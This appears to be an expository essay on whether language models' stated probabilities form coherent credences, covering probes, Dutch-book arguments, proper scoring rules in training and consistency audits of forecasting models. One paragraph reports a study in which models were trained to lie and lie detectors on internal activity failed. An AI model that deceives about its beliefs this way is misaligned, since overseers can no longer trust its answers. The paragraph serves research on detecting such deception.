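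The more serious objection is that a model's probabilities can depend on how a question is worded. "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" mean the same thing, but a model can assign different probabilities to "yes" after each. Keeling and Street therefore doubt that either probability is the model's credence. The same probabilities could also support the conclusion that the model has credences and that they are incoherent.

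Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model trained only to predict text has no beliefs, even if it represents the world in detail, because the purpose of its internal states is prediction rather than truth. On their view, a model can have beliefs if it is trained for truthfulness or given a camera or a collection of text that developers chose for its truth. Even then, an incoherent answer may come either from a fault in the model or from accurate learning of contradictory text. To separate these explanations, members of the same team trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text whose inconsistency they could control. The model's probabilities appeared to track the degree of incoherence in that text.

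### Stated numbers and repeated answers

Software usually picks each token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities, so a model that states "70%" might have stated "60%" on another run. Keeling and Street conclude that a single stated number can't directly reveal a credence. Asking the same question many times works better. If a model names David Fincher as a film's director in 95 of 100 conversations, its confidence in that answer is plausibly about 95%. The shares of the different names always add up to 100%, so credences measured this way can be incoherent only across different questions.

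The frequencies also depend on settings that the user chooses, such as temperature, a number that divides the network's scores before softmax. Low temperatures favor the most probable tokens, and high ones spread the probability more evenly. Suppose exactly one of three options is true, and the model is asked about each separately. At a temperature of 1, it gives "yes" a probability of one third and "no" two thirds each time, so the frequencies of "yes" add up to about 1. At a temperature of 0.5, each falls to 0.2 and the total to 0.6. At a temperature of 2, each rises to 0.41 and the total to 1.24. A user can thus make the frequencies incoherent, with a total below or above 1, without changing the network.

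Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature at which developers trained the model, typically 1, and sampling from all tokens rather than only the most probable ones. For one-word answers, the frequencies of the sampled answers then approach the model's own probabilities. This removes the distortion, but they still see no established mechanism that would make the frequencies reflect a credence.

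### Looking inside the network

Economists can find out what people believe by paying them according to a strictly proper score. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a model can't receive the payment and may not care about money. They recommend looking for an internal representation of truth instead, and set four conditions for calling it belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. The representation should be accurate on matters the model can be expected to know, coherent, uniform across subjects, and used by the model in producing its output.

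Making coherence a condition of belief is reasonable, since it is hard to say what someone believes if their answer changes with every rewording of the question. But if only fairly coherent representations count as credences, finding that a model's credences are fairly coherent does little to support the prediction about capable AI systems. A better test would first identify the representation by its accuracy and use, then check its coherence.

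The usual tool is a probe, a small separate program that takes the network's internal activity on a sentence and outputs a probability that the sentence is true. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained probes on activity from Meta's LLaMA 30b, using labeled true and false sentences. The probes were right 81–83% of the time on scientific facts they had not seen, but only 37–41% of the time on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. Training on the unnegated facts and on negations about companies raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53–60%. The probes had probably found some feature other than truth that correlates with it in simple sentences.

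They also tested a method by Collin Burns and colleagues that uses coherence instead of labels. It trains a probe to give a sentence and its negation outputs that add up to 1, and penalizes the probe for outputting 0.5 for everything. The trained probes met these conditions almost perfectly, but their accuracy was 50–57%, where 50% is the minimum possible. In the network's last layer, the average output was 0.968 for sentences without a negation and 0.035 for sentences with one. The probe had learned to detect the word "not", and its outputs were nearly coherent because exactly one sentence in each pair contained that word.

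Coherence cannot single out truth even in principle, because the probability that a sentence is true and widely believed, plus the probability that it is false or not widely believed, is also 1. The extra penalty in Burns's method favors 0.99 and 0.01 over 0.6 and 0.4, whatever the model's confidence, so its outputs can't be read as credences. Levinstein and Herrmann raise a similar worry about probes trained with labels. Someone whose uncle is always wrong about stocks can forecast well by reversing his advice, but the forecasts are not the uncle's opinions. Likewise, a probe may extract accurate probabilities that the model never uses.

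Later probes have done better with negation. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple statements also worked on logically transformed ones. It is still hard to show that a probe has found what a model believes, particularly if the model's answers are insincere. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving trained 13 models to give false answers and checked the models' written reasoning to confirm that they believed the opposite. When a prompt told the model to lie, detectors based on internal activity or output probabilities worked better in more capable models. All of them became much worse when the model had been trained to lie. Hofweber and colleagues accept a similar limit on their definition, which assumes that a model does not answer contrary to its beliefs.

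### Do stated probabilities fit decisions?

In people, credences guide action, so another approach is to check whether a model's stated probabilities could explain its decisions. In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this with four medical diagnosis tasks (structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children) and four models (GPT-5 with high reasoning, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout). For each patient, they asked the model for the probability of the condition and, in a separate conversation, asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They made no assumption about how bad the model considered each kind of mistake.

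The main test assumes that a credence reflects all the decision-maker's information about whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model states 30% for two patients, only one of whom is ill. If 30% is its real credence in both cases, the ill patient should be no more likely to receive the diagnosis. But in all 16 combinations of model and task, knowing whether the patient was ill helped predict the decision even when the stated probability was already known. The models' decisions therefore reflected information missing from their stated probabilities. The effect was often small. When a program that predicted the decisions was also given the patient's true condition, its error fell by less than 1% in four combinations and by 23% in the largest case.

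Random variation in the stated numbers may explain part of this. When Yamin and colleagues repeated the same question, the standard deviation of the answers ranged from 0.04 to 0.17. If a model has a stable credence but reports it with random errors, its decisions will contain information that any single report lacks. In 12 of the 16 combinations, the true diagnosis still improved the predictions significantly when the program also had the patient's data. That result is harder to interpret, because the model never saw the diagnosis and could have learned about it only from those data, though the program may not have extracted all the information they contained.

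The stated numbers had some relation to the decisions. As the stated probability rose, "yes" should have become more common relative to "no", and only one of the 16 combinations, Llama on diabetes, showed a significant violation of this. Yamin and colleagues also tested coherence directly, by comparing the probability of illness with a weighted average of the probabilities for subgroups of patients. The models that did best on the decision tests were not reliably the most coherent. A stated number can therefore help predict what a model will do without belonging to a coherent set.

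### Must a next-word predictor be incoherent?

Goldstein argues that the way language models produce answers guarantees incoherence. Suppose that A and B cannot both be true, and that a model's answers reflect three hypotheses about their probabilities.

| Hypothesis | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| P2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| P3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

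Each hypothesis is coherent. Asked about A in a fresh conversation, the model answers "30%" with probability 0.4, "10%" with probability 0.3 and "20%" with probability 0.3. Greedy selection picks "30%" for A and "40%" for B, both from P1. For "A or B", it picks "30%" over "70%", because P2 and P3 both give "30%" and their combined probability is 0.6. The model's answers are then 30%, 40% and 30%, but the first two require the last to be 70%. At these prices, the model would buy $100 tickets on A and B for $70 in total and sell one on "A or B" for $30, losing $40 whatever happens.

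The example needs three assumptions. The answers to different questions must all come from the same weighted hypotheses, a condition Goldstein calls semantic coherence. No hypothesis can have a weight of 0.5 or more. And there must be propositions, like those in the example, that the less likely hypotheses disagree about individually but agree about in combination. Incoherence is even easier to produce if the software draws answers at random instead of picking the most probable, because the answers about A and about "A or B" may come from different hypotheses.

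Averaging the answers removes the incoherence, because a weighted average of coherent credences is always coherent, as the geometry of the dominance theorem shows. The means are 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B". The medians are still incoherent, at 20%, 20% and 30%. Goldstein uses the same means to describe how a rational person would handle uncertainty about the three hypotheses. A researcher can approximate the means by asking each question many times, so the incoherence in this example comes from relying on single answers. A model that predicts the next word could also compute the means internally and state "21%".

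The argument also fails if the answers are nearly deterministic. If P1 has a weight above 0.5, greedy selection uses it for every question, and the answers are 30%, 40% and 70%. With random draws and a weight of 0.95, all three answers come from P1 about 86% of the time. Goldstein replies that training discourages such certainty, since spread-out predictions score better on varied text. But near-certain predictions score better under log loss where the text almost always continues in the same way. The variation that Yamin and colleagues measured suggests that stated probabilities are often far from deterministic, at least for medical cases, so Goldstein's assumption is realistic there even though the architecture doesn't guarantee it.

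Training on text can work against coherent answers. In Goldstein's simpler case, greedy selection would give consistent answers if the probability of "yes" for "A or B" were below 0.5 instead of 0.8. But if 80% of the training text affirms "A or B", lowering the probability to 0.49 raises the average log loss on that question from about 0.50 to 0.71. Training will therefore hold the probability near 0.8, and the model will keep denying A, denying B and affirming "A or B".

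All of this concerns cross-session coherence, which is coherence among answers given in separate conversations with no shared context. If a user asks about A, B and "A or B" in one conversation, the earlier answers become part of the text that the model continues, and a capable model can add 30% and 40% to get 70%. Goldstein accepts that nothing in principle prevents coherence within a conversation, and suggests that each conversation might contain a separate agent with its own beliefs. A second conversation could begin with 10% for A and 20% for B and be just as coherent, although it would disagree with the first.

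## Do current training methods reward coherent credences?

Pretraining fits a language model to a large collection of text. Post-training then changes how the model responds, usually by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can verify. A training stage directly rewards coherence only if it uses a strictly proper rule to score the credences that might conflict. Pretraining uses such a rule but applies it to predictions of text. Post-training usually doesn't score credences, although several research groups have recently begun to reward accurate stated probabilities.

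### What minimizes log loss

In the earlier example of text that affirms "A or B" 80% of the time, log loss held the model's probability of "yes" near 0.8. The same principle applies in any context. Let pᵢ be the frequency of each continuation after a given context, and let qᵢ be the model's probability for it. The expected log loss of p minus that of q is the sum of pᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ). Since ln x is never more than x − 1,

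Σ pᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) ≤ Σ pᵢ(qᵢ/pᵢ − 1) ≤ 0

with equality only if q and p are the same. So the minimizer of expected log loss is the true conditional distribution, which gives each continuation its actual frequency in that context. The losses for successive tokens add up to the loss for the whole text, so the ideal predictor also matches the frequencies of whole texts.

These are frequencies of statements, not chances that the statements are true. If 20% of the texts that name Australia's capital call it Sydney, the ideal predictor gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.2, even though the capital is Canberra. Real models only approximate this ideal. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that matching the distribution of text exactly would take a prohibitive amount of data.

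The approximation is good enough to make some models well calibrated. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, asked models each question many times, grouped the answers by meaning, and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. A model that is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them could lower its log loss by shifting some probability away from its most common answer across those questions. If that correction is easy to learn, pretraining should teach it. But the model can make the correction only if it can estimate, before writing the first word, how likely it is to end up with each answer. Tests on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters fit this account. Pretrained models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step first.

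### Coherent in one context, incoherent across two

Suppose every author in the training text affirms either A or its negation, but not both. After reading a passage, the ideal predictor might estimate a 70% chance that its author affirms A. It then assigns "yes" a probability of 0.7 if the passage continues with "Is A true?" and 0.3 if it continues with "Is A false?" These probabilities are coherent because each author's answers describe a possible world and the predictor averages over authors.

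This works only if the question reveals nothing further about the author. In real text, people who write "Was the moon landing faked?" may differ from people who write "Was the moon landing real?", and each group may tend to answer "yes". In this way, a predictor of contradictory text could give both a proposition and its negation a probability above 0.5, a possibility Hofweber and colleagues raised.

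Daniel Dragonevskiy proves a theorem about such cases in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*. Two authors write equal amounts of text. The first always asserts a certain claim, and the second always denies it. The first author uses style 1 with probability (1 + ρ)/2 and style 2 otherwise, and the second does the reverse. The number ρ ranges from 0, when style reveals nothing about the author, to 1, when it fully identifies the author. By Bayes' rule, the ideal predictor gives the claim a probability of (1 + ρ)/2 in style 1 and (1 − ρ)/2 in style 2.

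With ρ = 0.4, each author uses their favored style 70% of the time. Out of 100 texts, 50 are in style 1, and the author who asserts the claim wrote 35 of them. The ideal predictor therefore gives the claim probability 0.7 in style 1 and 0.3 in style 2. The table compares these answers with giving 0.5 in both styles. The Brier penalty in the table is the sum of the penalties for the two answers, each scored as a credence in the same claim.

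| Probability in style 1 | Probability in style 2 | Expected log loss on the text | Brier penalty if the claim is true | Brier penalty if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.611 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Pretraining rewards the predictor for answering 0.7 in style 1 and 0.3 in style 2, even though these answers are accuracy-dominated as credences in the claim. A trader could buy a dollar ticket on the claim for 30 cents in style 2 and sell one for 70 cents in style 1, gaining 40 cents whether or not the claim is true. Since the trade involves two tickets, the arbitrage profit is 0.2 per dollar ticket, or ρ/2 in general. More data and larger models would only bring the predictor closer to 0.7 and 0.3, because log loss does not compare the answers given in the two styles.

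Dragonevskiy accepts that the predictor is not being irrational, since style is evidence about who wrote the text, but argues that this evidence disappears when people use the model as an assistant. Users choose a language or format for their own reasons, and their choice carries no information about whether the claim is true. Log loss doesn't mark two wordings as equivalent, so training can't teach the model to ignore the difference.

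The objection is right that the predictor makes no error. The numbers 0.7 and 0.3 are correct probabilities for what two kinds of text will say, and they conflict only if someone reads them as credences in the claim. But the prediction about capable AI concerns credences about the world, and here pretraining rewards the model for not holding one consistent credence in the claim. How widely this reply applies depends on what changes between the two questions. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, recommends testing a model's coherence within a fixed role, such as weather forecaster, because it isn't clear that its probabilities should agree across roles. Asking a model to play a different character may change what the question means, but translating the question normally doesn't.

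Models give inconsistent credences across formats. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* reports tests of three Qwen2.5 models on the same propositions in a Russian yes-or-no format and an English true-or-false format. The average arbitrage profit was 0.151 at 1.5 billion parameters, 0.021 at 3 billion and 0.064 at 7 billion, so it did not decline steadily with size. These models had also gone through post-training, so the results don't isolate the effect of log loss.

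### Rewards that ignore confidence

In preference training, developers fit a reward to people's choices between pairs of answers, then adjust the model to increase that reward. They usually add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. With the standard penalty, ideal training multiplies the pretrained model's odds between two answers by e^(d/β), where d is the difference in their rewards and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a pretrained model gives one answer 70% of the time, on questions where that answer is right 70% of the time. If raters' choices lead to a reward 1 higher for that answer than for the alternatives, and β is 0.5, the trained model will give it about 95% of the time. The answer is still right only 70% of the time, so training has made a calibrated model overconfident.

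This calculation concerns how often a model gives each answer, which is also what Nakkiran and colleagues measured. They found that instruction tuning with reinforcement learning, which makes a model's highly rewarded responses more likely, systematically broke the calibration of pretrained models. Tian and colleagues found in 2023, however, that the confidence preference-trained models stated in words was better calibrated than their output probabilities.

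Developers train reasoning models largely on problems with checkable answers, often with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. Under this reward, an answer scores the same whether the model states 10% or 100% confidence in it. The reward does affect how likely the model is to give each answer, but it isn't a proper score for those probabilities. If one answer has a 70% chance of being right and the other 30%, a model that gives the first with probability x expects a reward of 0.7x + 0.3(1 − x), which is highest when x is 1 rather than 0.7.

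*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) discusses a small change that corrects this for multiple-choice questions. The model chooses an option at random according to its own probabilities. Its reward is 1 if the option is correct and 0 if it is not, minus the probability it gave that option. On average, the updates follow half the gradient of the Brier score. The correction matters most when the only training signal is whether the chosen option was right.

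Grading by correctness also discourages models from admitting ignorance. A model with a 10% chance of guessing someone's birthday correctly scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks use this kind of grading, so a developer who optimizes for benchmarks rewards confident guesses. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that calibration can therefore get worse while accuracy improves.

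### Rewarding stated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to follow each answer with a numerical confidence. The reward was 1 or 0 for correctness, minus the squared difference between the stated confidence and that 1 or 0. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states q, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − p) + (q − p)²] = p² − (q − p)²

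For any answer, the expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals the probability that the answer is right, p. The expected reward is then p², so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The correctness term matters because the model chooses which proposition training will score. Under a Brier penalty alone, a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 has no penalty, while an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected penalty of 0.25. A logarithmic penalty would cause the same problem even with the correctness term, since the honest answer's expected reward would be 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, compared with 0 for the wrong answer. The dominance theorem compares credences in a fixed list of propositions, so it does not rule out a model raising its reward by picking easy ones.

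The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and 20,000 questions from the HotpotQA dataset. Answering each question requires combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model had to answer those with incomplete evidence. They measured calibration error by grouping answers with similar stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

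| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model rewarded only for correctness was wrong on 37% of the HotpotQA questions and 46% of the others. Its calibration errors were almost exactly what they would have been if it had claimed 100% confidence every time. Prompting it to analyze its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had a calibration error of 0.09 even without such analysis, so most of the improvement came from the reward. In a second experiment on mathematics problems, the Brier term reduced calibration error from 0.26 to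 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy.

Other researchers have applied similar rewards to forecasting, where the answers become known later. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, mentions a 14-billion-parameter model that matched the accuracy of larger frontier models and was better calibrated. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 52,000 questions generated from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. They first used a reward equivalent to Damani and colleagues', and the model answered "Unknown", with confidence near 0, about 40% of the time. The formula p² explains why, since a guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of only 0.01. Adding another point for a correct answer raised this to 0.11, and the share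 of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

The choice among strictly proper scores also matters. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events, using a different score as the reward in each run. Of the two beta scores in the table, one penalizes errors more heavily at low probabilities and the other near 0.5. The results are for 965 new questions. The Brier score is averaged over these questions and counts only the probability of "yes".

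| Score used as the reward | Average Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 |
| Beta, low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 |
| Beta, near 0.5 | 0.173 | 0.095 |

All five scores have the same ideal forecast, but the models' forecasts were still some distance from it after 200 training steps. Training with the beta score that emphasizes probabilities near 0.5 barely improved calibration. The main comparison used one run per score, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

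*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model that searches for news before it forecasts. The model gives probabilities for all the possible outcomes of an event at several dates, and each forecast receives its own Brier reward. Training lowered its Brier score on new events from 0.731 to 0.626. Most of the improvement came from better probabilities rather than better searches. With the same articles, the trained model's score was about 0.06 lower than the original model's, whereas replacing the original model's articles with the trained model's lowered scores by only 0.01 to 0.02. The answer format already guarantees one part of coherence, because the probabilities must sum to 1.

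### When the algorithm changes the target

Even a strictly proper reward can produce distorted probabilities. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, samples several responses to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The subtraction doesn't change which forecast the training favors, but the division does.

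Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the model's sampled forecasts cluster around 0.7. Under a smooth, strictly proper score, the rewards for these forecasts vary 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, times as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does, because strict propriety ties the penalties for credence in falsehoods to those for credence in truths. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation removes this difference, so the cases in which the event doesn't happen count for too little. Ye and colleagues derive a formula for the forecast that the updates then favor. Here it gives odds of 2.33 × 2.33, or a forecast of about 0.84 instead of 0.7. Once the forecasts reach 0.84, the favored value moves to 0.93, and it continues toward certainty.

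In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) observed this process in a simulation with a logarithmic reward. Forecasts ended up at the highest available value when the true chance was above one half, and at the lowest when it was below. They also trained a language model to predict whether disrupting one gene would strongly affect the activity of others. Standard GRPO gave a calibration error of 0.29, compared with 0.04 when they omitted the division. Accuracy was almost the same, at 67% and 68%, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would miss the problem. The forecasting projects of Chandak, Turtel, Ye and their colleagues all omit the division.

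### Propositions that no score covers

The gradient argument applies only to propositions that are scored in training, and these projects score only a small fraction of the propositions on which a model's credences could conflict. The 7,076 questions used by Turtel and colleagues form about 25 million pairs, and the recorded outcomes show whether both events in each pair happened. But the training scored only the individual events, so it did not directly train the model's credences that both events in a pair would happen. Whether those credences are coherent depends on whether what the model learned about single events generalizes to pairs.

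Good calibration doesn't guarantee coherence. Suppose a model gives A a credence of 0.7 on every question in a set, and A is true in 70% of them. In separate sessions, it gives not-A a credence of 0.4 on half the questions and 0.2 on the other half, and not-A is true in 40% of the first half and 20% of the second. The model is perfectly calibrated about both A and not-A, but its two credences add up to 1.1 on half the questions and 0.9 on the rest, so it is incoherent on every question.

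A Brier score on A alone would still reward an improvement here, because the model's answers about not-A reflect information that its answers about A do not. Changing its credences in A to 0.6 and 0.8 would make the two sets of answers coherent and lower the average penalty for A from 0.21 to 0.20. Using information better can therefore make the model's answers coherent even if training never compares the two questions, but only if the model learns to use that information under both wordings.

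Damani and colleagues looked for a related kind of generalization. When only one of several answers can be right, a model's confidences in them should sum to at most 1. Their reward scored one answer at a time and did not include this sum. After training with the Brier term, the sums clustered around 1 on HotpotQA. On other tasks they exceeded 1, but by less than the sums from the model rewarded only for correctness.

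Chandak and colleagues tested coherence on forecasting questions that resolve as late as 2028, so the outcomes couldn't have been part of the training. Their measure is roughly the accuracy gain that a correction could guarantee however the questions resolve, which is the same idea as in the dominance theorem.

| Relation tested | Violation before training | Violation after training |
|---|---|---|
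| A conjunction and its parts | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| A claim and its consequence | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| Two wordings of one claim | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| A claim and its negation | 0.043 | 0.063 |
| Average of all ten tests | 0.031 | 0.026 |

The average violation fell by 15%, although the paper's main text reports 44%. Andrews cites the result as evidence that training on outcomes can reduce incoherence without targeting it. This holds for the average, but the violation for negation, the simplest relation, rose by 46%. Almost all the training questions asked for a single best answer, such as a name, and only about 2,000 were yes-or-no questions.

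Scoring negations directly does help. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* also reports training on factual questions with an added Brier penalty on propositions of known truth value and their negations. The penalty reduced the median arbitrage profit on negations from 0.282 to 0.118. But it did not reduce the average profit from asking the same question in two formats, which was 0.137 with the penalty and 0.116 without it.

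## How coherent are the probabilities that current models state?

An auditor can find incoherence in a model's answers before anyone knows how events turn out. If a model gives a 70% chance of rain and a 50% chance of no rain, its answers are incoherent whether or not it rains, because the two probabilities should sum to 100%. The auditor needs only the model's answers to logically related questions, so she can test forecasts about the distant future as easily as forecasts about tomorrow.

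### Identities that hold whatever happens

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) distinguishes three requirements that an audit can test. Extensionality requires a model to give an event the same probability however the event is described. Monotonicity requires an event to be at least as probable as any event that entails it. Normalization requires probabilities to satisfy exact sums. For example, if exactly one of several outcomes must occur, their probabilities must total 1. A model that violates any of these requirements is open to a Dutch book. To compare models, auditors also need to measure how incoherent the answers are, and they have used different measures.

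The simplest measure of incoherence is how far a model's stated probabilities depart from an identity that coherent probabilities must satisfy. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 about 24 pairs of events. One pair was whether a random day in England in 2025 would be rainy and whether it would be cold. For each pair of events, A and B, they asked separately for the probabilities of A, of B, and of combinations such as "A and B" and "B but not A". They combined the answers into expressions that equal zero for any coherent forecaster, such as P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B).

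All four models were incoherent, and their errors resembled those that psychologists have found in people. Expressions with equal numbers of added and subtracted terms averaged near zero. Those with one extra added term were too high, and those with two extra were higher still.

This is what one would expect if something pulls every answer toward 0.5. Zhu and Griffiths favor a theory of human judgment called the Bayesian Sampler, in which a person imagines some cases, counts how often the event occurs, and combines the count with a prior expectation. With N imagined cases, an underlying probability θ and a symmetric prior of strength β, the average answer is

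(Nθ + β)/(N + 2β)

The table shows the result for eight imagined cases and a β of 1.

| Event | Underlying probability | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.34 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.42 |
| A and B | 0.2 | 0.26 |
| A or B | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| B but not A | 0.2 | 0.26 |
| A but not B | 0.1 | 0.18 |

The underlying probabilities are coherent. The answers for A and B add up to 0.76, and so do the answers for "A and B" and "A or B", so the first identity holds. But the answers for A and "B but not A" add up to 0.60, when they should equal the 0.50 for "A or B". Splitting "A or B" into three exclusive parts instead of two raises the total to 0.70. The answers would still pass a check on negation, because the average answers for A and not-A would be 0.34 and 0.66, which add up to 1. A forecaster whose answers are all distorted can therefore pass an audit that tests only one or two identities.

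Zhu and Griffiths suggest that training to predict text produces this pattern, because such training can lead a model to behave as if it were combining evidence with a prior. A rival theory, in which random noise corrupts the imagined cases, fits their data about equally well.

### From identities to guaranteed gains

In 2023, Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed testing models for logical consistency on questions where people can't judge the answers. They found that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo were inconsistent even on simple checks such as negation. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) expanded the approach to ten checks, which Chandak and colleagues later used to test the forecaster they had trained. The table lists five of the ten.

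| Check | What coherent answers satisfy |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not-A) = 1 |
| Consequence, where A entails B | P(A) ≤ P(B) |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not-B) × P(not-B) |

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr had used a separate measure for each check, which made the results hard to add up or compare. Most of these measures also grew in proportion to the error, so answers of 0.5 and 0.6 for a claim and its negation counted as exactly as bad as 0.89 and 0.01. Paleka and colleagues replaced them with the largest profit that a trader could guarantee against a market maker whose prices start at the model's answers. The market maker pays the trader the improvement in logarithmic score that her new prices bring about. Her guaranteed profit is therefore the same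 quantity as the guaranteed accuracy gain in the dominance theorem, under the logarithmic score. For answers x and y to a claim and its negation, it is

−2 ln(√(x(1 − y)) + √((1 − x)y))

| Answer for A | Answer for not-A | Distance of the sum from 1 | Guaranteed profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.057 |

As in the earlier examples, the profit grows with the square of the error and is larger near 0 and 1. Paleka and colleagues count a set of answers as failing if the profit is at least 0.01. They allow some tolerance because a forecaster that gives 48% on one run and 50% on another isn't badly flawed.

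One study tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, on questions from prediction sites and questions generated from news articles. The models received each question separately. Forecasters with more consistent answers tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation was above 0.9 for some consistency checks, including the conditional check, but other checks were poor indicators of accuracy.

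GPT-4o wrote most of the related questions, which is a weakness of the method. If GPT-4o wrote a "negation" that left open a third possibility, a coherent forecaster could look incoherent. Paleka and colleagues had a language model screen the questions for such mistakes, but auditors can avoid the problem by choosing events whose logical relations follow from their definitions.

### Computing the arbitrage profit

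Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, chose events of that kind and tested all the answers together instead of selecting checks. The method, which Andrews had proposed a month earlier, applies de Finetti's Dutch-book theorem directly. Suppose a model states probabilities p₁ to pₙ for n events. A trader treats each probability as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. She buys bᵢ tickets on event i, or sells them if bᵢ is negative. If outcome j occurs, her gain is

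Σ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)

where Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. She chooses the bets that make her worst gain as large as possible. The sizes of her bets may add up to at most 1. Finding the best bets is a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem that computers can solve efficiently. Her guaranteed gain is the arbitrage profit.

The arbitrage profit also has a meaning that doesn't involve betting. It is the smallest ε for which some coherent set of credences lies within ε of every answer. If the profit is 0.02, the answers can be made coherent without changing any of them by more than two percentage points, but at least one has to change by two points or more. The measure that De Bona and Staffel describe adds up the changes instead, so answers of 0.6 for both a claim and its negation score 0.2 by their measure and 0.1 by Andrews and Sarkar's.

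Andrews and Sarkar illustrate the calculation with an especially incoherent set of answers about a stock's next-day return, measured in standard deviations. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 that the return would be between −1 and 0, and 0.3833 that it would be between 0 and 1. These add up to 0.7833, but in another session the model gave a probability of 0.8167 that the return would be between −1 and 1.

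The trader buys a third of a ticket on each of the narrower ranges, paying 0.2611 in total, and sells a third of a ticket on the wider range for 0.2722. If the return is between −1 and 1, she collects a third from one of the tickets she bought and owes a third on the one she sold. If the return is outside that range, no ticket pays anything. She keeps 0.0111 either way. Raising the model's two smaller answers by 0.0111 and lowering the largest by the same amount would make the three coherent. That change would reduce their total Brier penalty by at least 3 × 0.0111², or about 0.0004.

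### Fifteen models forecasting stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar applied this test to 15 models and 100 stock-days, each a single stock on a single date between August and December 2025. They gave the models the stock's previous 60 daily returns but not its name. They divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations. These ranges can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. The models gave the probability of each event in a separate session, so the test measures cross-session coherence. Every session began with the same instruction to act as a forecaster, which kept the model in a single role, as Andrews recommends.

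| Measure | Lowest of the 15 models | Highest of the 15 models | Pairs of models that differ significantly, out of 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrage profit | 0.002 | 0.199 | 101 |
| Average Brier score | 0.197 | 0.216 | 32 |

GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent model, and Mistral Small 3.2 was the least. On average, GPT-OSS-120B's answers could be made coherent by moving each one by no more than about a fifth of a percentage point, whereas Mistral's needed changes of up to 20 points. Even GPT-OSS-120B was measurably incoherent, with a profit of at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding can't account for this, because the models reported four decimal places, and rounding at that precision can create a profit of at most 0.00005.

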